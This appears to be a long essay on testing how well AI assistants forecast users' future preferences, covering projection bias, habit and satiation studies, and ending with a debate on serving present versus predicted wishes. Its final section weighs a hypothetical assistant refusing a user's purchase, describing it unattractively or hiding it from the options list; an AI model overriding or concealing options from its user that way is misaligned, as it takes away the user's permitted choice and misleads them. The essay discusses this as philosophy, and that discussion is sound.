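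Suppose a hungry person rates a snack 6, will rate it 3 when full, and predicts a rating of 4.5. Then 4.5 = (1 − α) × 3 + α × 6, so α is 0.5. The person knows that the snack will appeal less but expects only half of the drop. In general,

α = (prediction − later rating) ÷ (present rating − later rating).

Measured values of α can fall below 0, when a person predicted too much change, or above 1, when they predicted change in the wrong direction. Loewenstein and his co-authors mention noise as a possible example of the wrong direction, since people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated. The calculation is also unreliable when tastes barely change. If a rating falls from 6 to 5.5 and the person predicted 6.5, α is 2, although the prediction was only one point off. A tester should therefore estimate α from group averages rather than single forecasts.

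The formula uses the same α for every state, which Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge is too simple. Someone who has never taken cocaine may be worse at imagining addiction than at imagining thirst. People may also predict hunger when full much better than they predict fullness when hungry. Estimating α separately for each kind of state and each direction of change is safer.

The bias does more harm when people can choose when to commit. Suppose a 30-day class pass costs $75 and is worth $2 a day to Ruth on average, or $60 in all. On a morning when it feels worth $4 a day, an α of 0.5 leads her to expect $3 a day, or $90, so she buys it. She wouldn't buy it on a bad morning, but she could still buy it on a later good one. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people with repeated chances to buy, and no easy way to undo a purchase, buy too much on average. For the same reason, users probably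 give an assistant many of their long-term instructions on days when they are unusually keen.

### Choosing next week's snack

The snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen is the clearest demonstration of projection bias. They approached 200 people at work in Amsterdam, either just after lunch, when most would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They offered each person a free snack in a week's time, at one of the same two times of day. People could choose fruit or something unhealthy, such as crisps or a Mars bar. A week later the researchers came back and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the first choice.

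The table shows the share of people who chose an unhealthy snack. Each row covers 50 people, and the last column is calculated from the number who switched.

| When choosing in advance | When receiving the snack | Unhealthy, chosen in advance | Unhealthy, chosen at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

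Being hungry when choosing in advance raised the share of unhealthy choices by an average of 19 percentage points (22 among people who would be hungry later and 16 among those who would be full). Expecting to be hungry later raised it by an average of 33 points, so people did allow for their later hunger, but not enough.

These two effects are enough to estimate α. Under the formula, a change in the later state moves the prediction by (1 − α) times the true difference in taste, and a change in the present state moves it by α times that difference. So

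α = effect of present state ÷ (effect of present state + effect of later state) = 19 ÷ (19 + 33) = 0.37.

The figure is rough because it uses percentages as if they were utilities. The method is still useful for testing models because it requires only forecasts and no record of what anyone later wanted.

The last column shows that a tester who counts the whole change between early and later choices as projection bias would greatly overstate the bias. Of the people who were full both times, 26% chose an unhealthy snack in advance and 70% chose one when the time came. Their hunger hadn't changed, so projection bias can't explain the difference. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the appeal of immediate pleasure, and suggest that people try to impose on their future selves a self-control they won't exercise now.

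### Coats and convertibles

People also project when they spend their own money. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied mail orders for cold-weather items. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the buyer was 3.95% more likely to return the item. Buyers seem to expect more use from a winter coat when they order it on a cold day, although one day's weather barely affects how much they will use it.

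*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* used data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel drives depended heavily on the weather that day. The ease of test-driving a convertible in fine weather doesn't seem to fully explain this, because cloud cover, which doesn't prevent a test drive, also had a large effect on sales, and the weather influenced even people who had owned a convertible before. Buyers were also more likely to trade a car in quickly if they had bought it on an unusually fine day, which suggests that some of these purchases were mistakes.

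The effect on returns is small, and a coat is a much simpler purchase than a year of gym classes. But both studies involve real decisions, and the passing state was only the weather. An assistant that treats every order as equally good evidence of a lasting wish will make some of these mistakes for the user.

### The end-of-history illusion

People may also underestimate how much they will change over a decade. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, many recruited through the website of a French television programme. In one study, everyone took a personality test. Some then took it again as they would have answered ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to answer in ten years' time. The researchers compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as the changes 30-year-olds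 predicted and those 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The same was true of their values and of preferences such as their favourite music and food.

Remembered change may differ from actual change. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the finding would be easier to believe with data on how much people had really changed. Quoidbach and his co-authors had partly anticipated this by comparing their personality results with changes measured in an earlier sample, and by asking about favourites because people should remember those fairly well.

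A more serious objection applies even if everyone's memory is perfect. Suppose Ruth rates early classes 4 and knows that in ten years she will rate them either 2 or 6, with both equally likely. Her best single prediction is 4, so a researcher would record a predicted change of zero, even though Ruth is certain that her rating will move by two points. People looking back on such a change know its direction, so they report the full two points.

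Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If everyone has a 40% chance of changing their favourite food, each person is more likely not to change, so all of them could sensibly answer that they don't expect to, and 40% of them would be wrong. The illusion may well be real, but the gap between predictions and memories doesn't show how large it is. Asking people for the probability of a change would have been a better test.

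### Why flat forecasts are weak evidence

With HorizonBench, Li and colleagues released a 13-week dataset that includes people's forecasts of their own ratings. They suggest using these forecasts to test for projection bias, which would make the forecasts flatter over time than the ratings people later report. But an unbiased forecaster's predictions will also be flatter whenever part of the change is unpredictable.

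Suppose four users all give a class a rating of 4 in January. Ruth and Sam are about to start late shifts, which lower people's ratings by one point on average. Tara and Umar are about to move next door to the gym, which raises ratings by one point on average. Everything else that happens to them is unpredictable.

| | Actual change | Unbiased forecast | Forecast with α = 0.5 | Overreacting forecast |
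|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −3 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Sam | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Tara | +3 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Umar | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Average size of change | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average squared error | | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |

The unbiased forecaster has the smallest errors, even though it predicts changes half as large as the actual ones. The overreacting forecaster's predicted changes are exactly as large as the actual ones on average, but it has the largest errors. A tester who looked only at flatness would wrongly conclude that the first forecaster is biased and the second is not.

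### Comparing actual change with predicted change

A better test is a regression, which fits a line through the data:

actual change = *a* + *b* × predicted change.

The slope *b* is how much people changed, on average, for each point of predicted change. In the example it is 1 for the unbiased forecaster, 2 for the one with an α of 0.5, and 0.5 for the one that overreacts. A slope above 1 means the forecaster underpredicted change, and a slope below 1 means it overpredicted. If projection bias is the only fault, the slope equals 1 ÷ (1 − α).

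The slope can miss an error that affects everyone equally. Suppose every new gym member's keenness falls by two points and a model predicts a fall of one point for each. The predictions don't vary, so there is no slope to calculate. The tester should therefore also compare the average predicted change with the average actual change, keeping the plus and minus signs. People's unpredictable ups and downs tend to cancel out in these averages, but a shock that hits everybody, such as a flu epidemic, does not.

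Measurement error in the starting rating causes a subtler problem. If Tara means 4 but answers 3 by mistake, a correct forecast of 5 looks like a predicted rise of two points. When she later answers 5, her actual change also looks like two points. The same mistake raises both numbers, which pulls the slope towards 1 and hides the bias. In the example, the forecaster with an α of 0.5 has a true slope of 2. If the starting ratings contained random errors of about one point that the forecaster did not copy (a variance of 1), the measured slope would be about

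(2 × 0.25 + 1) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 1.2,

where 0.25 is the variance of the predicted changes. That implies an α of only 0.17.

The remedy is to collect two extra starting ratings, a day or two apart, and show neither to the model. The tester can then calculate

slope = covariance of (later − first) and (forecast − second) ÷ covariance of (forecast − first) and (forecast − second),

where "first" and "second" are the two extra ratings. As long as the errors in those ratings are unrelated, they don't affect the result on average. Random variation in the forecasts themselves would still lower the slope, so it also helps to run the model several times and average its forecasts.

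Even a well-measured slope doesn't prove projection bias. A slope above 1 could come from a model that always predicts small changes, whatever state the user is in. Projection bias can also produce a slope below 1 when people forecast how an event will affect their happiness. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later with and without one. Those who got a transplant ended up less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those who didn't ended up happier. They had predicted too large an effect because they underestimated how much they would get used to either outcome.

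### Changing the user's present state

An experiment like Read and van Leeuwen's comes closer to isolating the bias. The tester gives a model two copies of Ruth's history that differ only in the last message. In the first she has slept well, and in the second she has had four hours' sleep because of a neighbour's party. From each copy, the model forecasts the probability that she will want the 6 a.m. class on 15 April. One night's sleep in January should hardly matter in April, so if the forecast is 60% from the first copy and 40% from the second, the model is probably projecting.

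The test must use a present state that doesn't help predict the later one. "I'm exhausted these days" could point to a lasting problem, and a model would then be right to lower its forecast. A passing state can also have a lasting effect through the choices people make in it. In the snack experiment, 87% of people who had been hungry when choosing in advance took an unhealthy snack a week later, compared with 79% of those who had been full. That difference could be chance, but Read and van Leeuwen suspect that people partly stuck to their first choice. With data from real people, a fair test checks whether the present state shifts the model's forecast more than it shifted people's later choices.

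The tester should also vary the later state, for example by saying that Ruth will be on holiday in the week of 15 April or will be working nights that week. Harry and colleagues found that language models' replies hardly depended on the user's state of mind. A model that ignored the user's state altogether would show no projection bias in the first half of the experiment, but it would fail the second half because it would make the same forecast for a holiday as for a week of nights. If the present state moves a model's forecasts by 10 points and the later state moves them by 30, the earlier formula gives an α of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

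Another check is to ask for the same forecast repeatedly as the date approaches. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, gives the example of Anna, a student with an α of 0.5 who finds studying more unpleasant the longer she does it. When she is rested, she plans to study for six hours. After two hours she plans to stop at four, and she actually stops at three. Her revisions all shorten the plan, whereas an unbiased forecaster's revisions should average out to zero, because its forecast should already include any change it could foresee. If a model's forecasts for April keep moving away from what users wanted in January, its January forecasts were too close to what users wanted then.

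### Imitating a forecast and making one

A tester might ask a model to predict what Ruth would say today if asked what she will want in April, or what she will want when April comes. If Ruth rates the class 6 now, predicts she will rate it 4.5 in April, and then rates it 3, the right answer is 4.5 to the first question and 3 to the second.

A model should reproduce projection bias when it imitates a user, but the same bias is an error when it forecasts what the user will want. A simulated gym member who foresaw exactly when they would lose interest would not be a realistic stand-in for the people who buy annual memberships. A single score for "predicting the user" would hide the difference between the tasks, because a model that imitated people perfectly would also imitate their mistakes.

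Li and colleagues' dataset allows both tests on the same people. One test uses their self-forecasts as the correct answers, and the other uses their later ratings. If a model gives nearly identical answers to the two questions for people who misjudged their own tastes, it isn't separating the tasks. Its regression slope in the forecasting task would show whether it also underpredicts change. Li and colleagues do not report either test for language models, and HorizonBench tests only updating, so its results can't be used to estimate α for any model.

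### Estimating the bias of individual users

If an assistant knew how strong a particular user's projection bias was, it could correct for it when the user made a long-term request. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, tried to estimate this bias from purchases on Steam, an online shop for video games. In their model, someone who wants one game can buy it alone or in a discounted bundle with others. The bundle is worth buying only if the person will want the other games later.

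Probe represents the person's belief about this as

perceived probability = (true probability)^*k*,

where *k* is a number that the model learns from purchase records. If *k* is 1, there is no bias. If the true probability is 25%, a *k* of 0.5 gives a perceived probability of 50%, and a *k* of 2 gives about 6%. A similar formula, with its own exponent, covers the probability of not wanting the other games. Both exponents depend on the user and on the game they set out to buy.

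Li and Zhao tested the model on 197,438 purchases by 20,899 users. Its F1 score for predicting who would buy a bundle was 0.709 with personal exponents and 0.569 with every exponent fixed at 1. They conclude that projection bias exists and varies from person to person.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the study never observed whether anyone later wanted the extra games. It estimated the "true" probability from how many people bought the bundle compared with the main game, and used the same figure for everyone. Someone who loves strategy games and correctly expects to play all five in a bundle would therefore appear to overestimate their future wants. The personal exponents may instead reflect differences in taste, or a fondness for bargains. Giving everyone the same biased exponents raised the score only from 0.569 to 0.570, so nearly all of the improvement came from letting the exponents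 differ between people.

The choices are also partly guesswork, because the records show what people bought but not what else the shop offered them. Li and Zhao assumed that anyone who bought a bundle had originally wanted the game in it that they later played most, and that anyone who bought a single game had seen the cheapest bundle containing it.

The formula in Probe also doesn't depend on what the user wants now, so it leaves out the projection of current wants that gives projection bias its name. Li and Zhao describe the user as having no current demand for the extra games. Projection bias should then make people underestimate how much they will want those games, but the exponents for most users who had bought a bundle implied that they overestimated it.

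The Steam data could support a better test, because they include how long people played each game. A tester could use a user's earlier purchases to estimate how likely they were to play the extra games in a bundle, and then check whether the user played them. Users who repeatedly bought bundles and left most of the games unplayed would be much better candidates for a correction than users who bought a lot of bundles.

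## Testing forecasts of habits and acquired tastes

If Ruth goes to the gym three times a week until April, the visits may change how much she wants to go. She might form a habit, tire of the classes, or find them better than she expected. A forecaster who has corrected for projection bias still has to predict which of these will happen, and the prediction matters most when something interrupts her routine.

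### A stock of past visits

Economists often model a habit as a stock that grows when a person does something and shrinks when they stop. In their study of phone use, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, use the formula

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's consumption),

where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. The larger the stock, the more the person wants.

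Suppose ρ is 0.5 and Ruth wants 0.6 + 0.4 × stock classes a week. If she goes once a week, her stock settles at 1 and she wants exactly one class. Her employer then pays her to go three times a week for four weeks. Her stock rises to 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2 after the first week, then to 2.5, 2.75 and 2.88. When the payments stop, she wants 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.88 = 1.75 classes a week.

If she then goes as often as she wants, she wants 1.53 classes the following week and 1.37 the week after, with the number gradually returning to one. But if the gym closes for four weeks, her stock halves each week and falls to 0.18. When the gym reopens, she wants only 0.67 classes a week, fewer than before the payments began, because the closure has worn away her old habit too.

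### Why a break matters

Satiation works in the opposite direction. As *Is variety the spice of life?* notes, most psychological and economic theories of taste assume that people enjoy pleasant things less as they repeat them. Suppose the number of classes Ruth wants each week is 1.4 − 0.4 × stock. She again starts at one class, but after the paid month she wants only 0.25. After the closure, which gives her time to recover, she wants 1.33.

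Learning changes what she believes about the class. Suppose the paid month begins with a new teacher, whose classes Ruth expects to rate 4 out of 7. She gives this expectation as much weight as four classes' worth of experience. She then attends 12 classes and rates them 6 on average, so her new expectation is

(4 × 4 + 12 × 6) ÷ 16 = 5.5.

If each extra point makes her want another half a class a week, she now wants 1.75 classes a week. Unless she forgets what the classes were like, she will still want 1.75 after the closure.

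| Cause of the change | Classes wanted before the paid month | Just after it | After a four-week closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1 | 1.75 | 0.67 |
| Satiation | 1 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Learning | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Habit and learning look identical at the end of the month, so a test that stopped there could not show whether a forecaster understood which one was behind the change. Real changes will usually be a mixture of the two, but the break still shows how much of an increase was habit.

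Learning is also harder to predict than habit or satiation. Those depend on how often Ruth goes, which she may know in advance, while learning depends on how much the classes surprise her. She can't predict whether they will turn out better or worse than she expects, because if she thought they would be better than a 4, she would already expect more than a 4. A model can improve on her forecast only if it knows something she doesn't, such as how other beginners rated the same teacher.

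### What people foresee

People seem to expect satiation even when it doesn't happen. Kahneman and Snell asked participants to predict how their liking for something would change over a week, and then exposed them to it every day. They used plain yogurt in the main study, ice cream in a pilot, and short pieces of music in both. Participants most often predicted that their liking would fall, even where it rose or an initial dislike faded.

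The changes individuals predicted in their tastes had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced. Tastes were fairly stable overall, which left less change to predict and makes a low correlation less surprising. But some people came to like the thing more and others less, and their predictions hardly reflected this difference. A language model could easily have learned the same rule that people get bored with repetition, so a test should include some things that people grow to like.

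The evidence on gym habits is weaker than it first appeared. Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not go to a gym regularly. They paid everyone $25 for a single visit so that unfamiliarity with the gym wouldn't keep anyone away later. They then offered a randomly chosen half $100 for going twice a week for four weeks. Just before and just after those four weeks, everyone predicted their attendance in five later weeks.

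Acland and Levy reported that the offer raised attendance by 0.19 visits a week over the eight weeks after it ended. Most of the increase disappeared after a four-week winter break, as it would if it came from habit. Participants apparently hadn't predicted how strong the habit would be. Acland and Levy estimated that it added as much to the appeal of a visit as a $2.60 payment would have, while participants had expected the equivalent of $0.16.

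However, März (2019) showed in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* that the habit result rested on misreported statistical estimates. The correct estimates do not confirm that a habit formed. If none did, the participants were right not to predict one at first, but the paid group may have become too optimistic after a month at the gym. Both groups lowered their forecasts over that month, the paid group by 0.42 visits a week less.

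Other experiments don't settle whether paying people to exercise creates a habit. Charness and Gneezy had earlier made a similar $100 offer and found an increase of 0.64 visits a week, but Carrera and colleagues found no lasting effect from smaller payments. A tester therefore has to establish that a habit formed before marking a forecaster down for missing it. Acland and Levy's participants also predicted at least twice as many visits as they made, whether or not they received the $100 offer, so a gym forecast can be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to habit.

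The evidence from phones is stronger. Allcott and colleagues tracked the screen time of 1,933 American adults in 2020. They offered a random quarter of the participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of six kinds of app, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers. The offer covered three weeks, and participants heard about it three weeks before it began.

| Three-week period | Effect of the offer on daily use |
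|---|---|
| Before the payments began | −5 minutes |
| While the payments were in force | −56 minutes |
| First period afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Second period afterwards | −12 minutes |

These figures give a rough estimate of ρ. Let *b* be the extra use that each unit of stock makes a person want, like the 0.4 in Ruth's formula. In the model, the first effect after the payments is ρ*b* times the effect during them, so ρ*b* = 19 ÷ 56 = 0.34. Each later effect is ρ + ρ*b* times the one before, so ρ + ρ*b* = 12 ÷ 19 = 0.63. That makes ρ about 0.29 for a three-week period. The model then predicts a reduction of about 8 minutes in the next period. The calculation leaves out the small reduction before the payments began, and assumes that people don't cut back today to want less tomorrow.

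If people had learned something lasting, such as that they don't miss Facebook, the effect should not have faded by a third in three weeks. Habit therefore probably explains at least part of the effect, though two measurements can't rule out that learning contributed too.

Participants predicted all this well on average. They expected the payments to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and they correctly expected some of the reduction to last. Cutting back before the paid period would have made it easier, but they hardly did so. Allcott and colleagues calculate that they cut back early by only 12% as much as people who fully took habit into account would have. A tester who inferred people's forecasts from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they didn't know about the habit.

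These averages don't show that each person could predict their own habit. The participants also had long experience with their phones, and the surveys reminded them of their recent use. People trying plain yogurt for a week had much less information on which to base their predictions.

### Habits in using AI

The way people use AI assistants seems to settle early. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed the conversations of 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and found that individual users changed very little. In a separate sample of all conversations, simple factual questions fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while research and writing tasks became more common. Most of this shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, rather than from existing users learning to use the assistant for harder work.

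To estimate the average-drift baseline, a tester has to follow the same people over time. Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex over time, while the corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large. A tester who used monthly averages of whoever was using the product would therefore predict far too much change.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how people phrase their requests, separately from what they ask for. They used about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Wording that people used early recurred 5 to 50 times more often. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, users' patterns formed within their first three to five conversations. Users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a forecaster should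 expect habits to loosen when a product changes.

Recurring phrases may reflect a personal style that people had long before they used a chatbot. A tester could check this by randomly assigning new users different example requests and seeing whether they keep using the wording. WildChat is also an unusual sample. It has too many heavy users, according to Hicke and Tomlinson, and it identifies people only by internet address. Even a real habit of phrasing is weak evidence of what someone wants, since a user who is going off meat can still ask for dinner ideas in the same words every week.

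### Liking it less and wanting it more

Talking to an AI system can also change how much people want to talk to one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to five versions of the model, which they made by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant the model was warm, expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user.

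After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the colder ones more engaging, by about the same amount. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the version they used had no clear effect on this rating a month later.

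A forecaster who relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would later enjoy the warm versions and missed their growing attachment.

Kirk and colleagues treat sadness at the end of the week as a sign of wanting, but this sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. They may have been reacting to the ending rather than wanting AI companionship steadily more over the month. Because the study took its last measurements on the final day, it can't show whether the wish for companionship would have faded during a break, like a habit, or lasted, like something people had learned about themselves.

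Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their liking and wanting changed:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% of people whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing signs of dependency. But liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two changes had been unrelated, 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would have been in this group. Since the observed share was lower, liking and wanting moved together more often than chance would produce. Some people must also be in the group only because their ratings were noisy.

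The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more convincing. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person came to like it less but want it more. When the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics, there was one more such person for every 11.

### Experiences that can't be tried first

Ruth can try a gym class and stop going if she dislikes it, but she can't try out having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can work out the value of such an experience for themselves in advance. As Villiger (2026) explains in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, people can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, and doing so may also change what they care about. For example, someone who loves parties may come to prefer evenings at home after having a child.

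One reply is that millions of people have already become parents, and their accounts are evidence. Other people's reports can be useful, as Gilbert and colleagues' speed-dating experiment showed. An AI system could collect thousands of reports from parents and give the most weight to parents who once resembled the user.

Villiger argues that this would not be enough, because the data needed to predict the value of such an experience don't exist. In standard decision theory, values are numbers on a scale with no natural zero or unit, like temperatures. A traveller who hears that it is 30 degrees abroad can't decide whether to pack a coat without knowing if that means Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can convert one scale to the other using two shared points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Villiger thinks there are no such points for converting one person's values into another's.

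Verbal ratings, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to collect. But people may mean different things by the same words, and how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value to them. Inferring preferences from choices doesn't help either, because the people who chose to become parents didn't know how much they would value parenthood.

Researchers in medical ethics have proposed using patients' own emails and social media posts to predict which treatment they would want if they could not decide for themselves. Villiger replies that these predictions still depend on generalising from other people, because a person's own data only place them in a narrower group. A system might notice that Ruth watches a lot of baby videos, but it could not use this to predict how she would value parenthood unless it also knew how parenthood turned out for others who watched them.

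The prediction could still be accurate, even though this is a good objection to calling it a reading of Ruth's own values. A tester can ask expectant parents and a model to predict how the parents will rate their lives a year after the birth, then collect the ratings. The tester doesn't need a common scale of value, because the forecasts are only about what each person will later answer. If the model is more accurate than both the parents' own forecasts and the average rating of earlier parents, it has found useful information about individuals. If it does equally well when given somebody else's emails, the personal data didn't improve its predictions.

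Such a test could not show how satisfied the same people would have been without a child. Parents' average ratings may also be too optimistic a guide for someone undecided, because many people who expected to dislike parenthood will have avoided it. For less drastic choices, lotteries can help. If a study abroad programme has too many applicants and draws names at random, the applicants who miss out show how much the others' tastes would probably have changed at home.

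Villiger also considers what would follow if AI could predict both the value of parenthood and how it would change a person. The person would still have to decide how to weigh their present values against their future ones, and no measure of forecasting accuracy can settle that.

### Running a test with a break

To separate habit, satiation and learning, a tester must control how often people do something and then have everyone stop for a while. For example, when a gym introduces a new class, the tester could recruit people who have never tried it and pair those with similar ages, exercise histories and initial interest. Within each pair, a coin toss decides who gets 12 free sessions over four weeks and who gets only one. The gym then suspends the class for everyone for four weeks, because people who stop by choice may already have lost interest.

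1. Before the first session, each participant forecasts how much they will enjoy and want the class at each later date, under both schedules. The model makes the same forecasts from the same information.
2. After each session, participants rate how much they enjoyed it.
3. At the end of the four weeks, and again at the end of the break, they say how many sessions they would book for the following week if all were free.
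4. Everyone attends one session after the break and rates it.

The main result is the gap between the two groups in how many sessions they would book. If the frequent group wants more sessions at the end of the month and the gap closes during the break, the cause was probably habit. If the gap remains, learning is more likely. If the frequent group wants fewer sessions at the end of the month but catches up during the break, the sessions produced satiation.

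These averages can hide learning, because pleasant and unpleasant surprises cancel out. Everyone attends the first session, so each person's enjoyment of it can be compared with their forecast. If people who enjoyed it more than they had forecast still want more sessions after the break, they have probably learned something lasting about their tastes.

The tester can score the model's forecasts of each person's answers against the usual baselines, including the person's own forecasts. Because nobody follows both schedules, the tester can't measure how the extra sessions affected any one person, and can check only whether the model predicted the average effect.

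Detecting a small effect takes a lot of people. If the number of sessions people want per week has a standard deviation of 1.5, a study needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a session. For a gap of 0.2, close to what Acland and Levy reported, it needs about 880. Pairing similar people reduces these numbers somewhat.

Paying participants for accurate forecasts could distort the results, because someone who predicted three visits might make a third just to collect the money. This may not be a serious problem when payments are small. Allcott and colleagues offered people $1 or $5 for predicting their daily phone use to within 15 minutes, and the larger reward had almost no effect on how much they used their phones.

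Before recruiting anyone, the tester can ask the model to forecast the same user's wishes with and without a four-week closure. If the two forecasts match, the model is treating any change during the first month as permanent.

The same design would work for AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues' experiment already varied what people were exposed to and for how long. Researchers could repeat it with forecasts made before the first conversation and a final survey after a month without access. The survey would show whether people still want an AI companion once they are out of the habit of talking to one.

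## Whether an assistant should serve present or predicted wishes

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant in January to buy her a year's pass to the 6 a.m. classes at her gym. The pass costs less than twelve monthly passes, but the gym gives no refunds. The assistant estimates a 20% chance that she will still want the classes in April, and its estimates are well calibrated. Buying the year's pass would serve her present wish, while buying a monthly pass would serve the wish it expects her to have. The assistant could tell her the estimate, but if she still wanted the year's pass, it would still have to choose.

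### The case for present wishes

One reason to buy the pass is that Ruth has authority over her own life. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. The gym can tell Ruth how often other members come, but she knows best how much she cares about getting fit.

This argument is much stronger for what she values in January than for what she will value in April. If she says she will still be keen in April, she is making a forecast, and someone with the gym's attendance records might make a better one. But her authority may not depend on her forecast being right. Most people think an adult may waste her own money on a pass she hardly uses, and more accurate forecasts wouldn't change that.

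A second reason to serve present wishes is that the forecast could be wrong, but this reason holds only if wrongly refusing a request is much worse than wrongly granting it. Suppose 100 users make Ruth's request and the assistant estimates that each has a 20% chance of still wanting the classes later. Refusing them all would let down about 20 people, while buying all the passes would leave about 80 with one they no longer want. The risk of error favours buying the passes only if a wrong refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrong purchase.

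But the example assumes a calibrated forecast. None of the tests described earlier showed that a model can predict changes in one person's wishes better than simple baselines, so an assistant has little basis for trusting its 20% figure. For now, this lack of evidence is a good practical argument for doing what users ask, but models that forecast better would weaken it.

The third reason is that overriding Ruth would be paternalism, or interfering with someone for their own good. According to *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks paternalism is wrong because it intrudes on a person's rational agency in a way that treats them as inferior. Cholbi distinguishes three powers that others can interfere with: recognising that something is worth choosing, deciding between options, and acting on the decision. Interference is hardest to justify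 with the first power and easiest with the last.

An assistant could interfere with any of these powers. It could leave the year's pass off the list of options, describe it unattractively, or present it fairly and then refuse to buy it. Hiding the pass is the worst of these on Cholbi's ranking. It is also the hardest to detect, because Ruth never learns that the gym sells one, and a tester who looks only for open refusals will miss it.

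### People whose ends will change

The objection to paternalism is weaker when a person's values are going to change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in our relation to our later selves is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character, and that these connections can be strong or weak. If they are weak, harming one's later self is more like harming somebody else, and most people accept interference to prevent harm to others.

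*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* applies this to Cholbi's example of a recovered alcoholic who worries that her adult child will start to drink. Fifty years later, the child could be ill, depressed and very different from the person who took the first drink. The paper argues that the parent would not be wrong to interfere, even if that meant interfering with the child's power to see alcohol as worth choosing. A defender of Cholbi could reply that people own their later selves and may shape them as they like. But the self who chooses is the person at one particular time, and it is unclear why that self should own all the others.

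There is also an argument for interfering that doesn't treat the later self as a different person. Imagine a woman of 25 who cares far more about her youth than her old age. She saves nothing, knows that she may regret it and accepts that cost. At 75 she is poor and thinks her earlier values were mistaken. Each of the usual objections to making her save is weaker than it first seems:

- At 25 she is the best judge of her present values, but she may be no better than anyone else at predicting her later ones.
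- Letting her live entirely by her own values at 25 leaves her unable to do so at 75.
- Making her save needn't imply that her judgement is poor. She makes two competent judgements at different ages, and they conflict.

This shows that her later wishes count, but not that they always outweigh her present ones. The argument is convincing only if the change is reasonably likely, the loss is serious, and she will have no practical way to repair it later. It wouldn't justify stopping someone from getting a tattoo, since many people keep liking theirs and those who don't can usually live with it or have it removed. It also wouldn't justify refusing Ruth her pass, because the most she can lose is the price.

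### The case for predicted wishes

The main argument for predicted wishes is that the user's later self has to live with the result. People already accept this when they plan. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a man called Erik who can pay his pension scheme an extra £50 this month to get a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. Erik loves such rides now but probably won't at ninety, so he has good reason to refuse.

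A defender of present wishes can agree, because Erik wants his older self to enjoy himself, so refusing the offer serves a wish he has today. The two positions conflict only when someone foresees a later wish and rejects it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can irreversibly commit a tenth of his future pension to charity. He wants to do it, although he knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

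Most everyday requests are more like Erik's. If the assistant tells Ruth that people often lose interest in early classes, she may well ask for a monthly pass, and her present and predicted wishes no longer conflict. An assistant that treats every predicted change as a conflict between present and future will interfere more often than it needs to.

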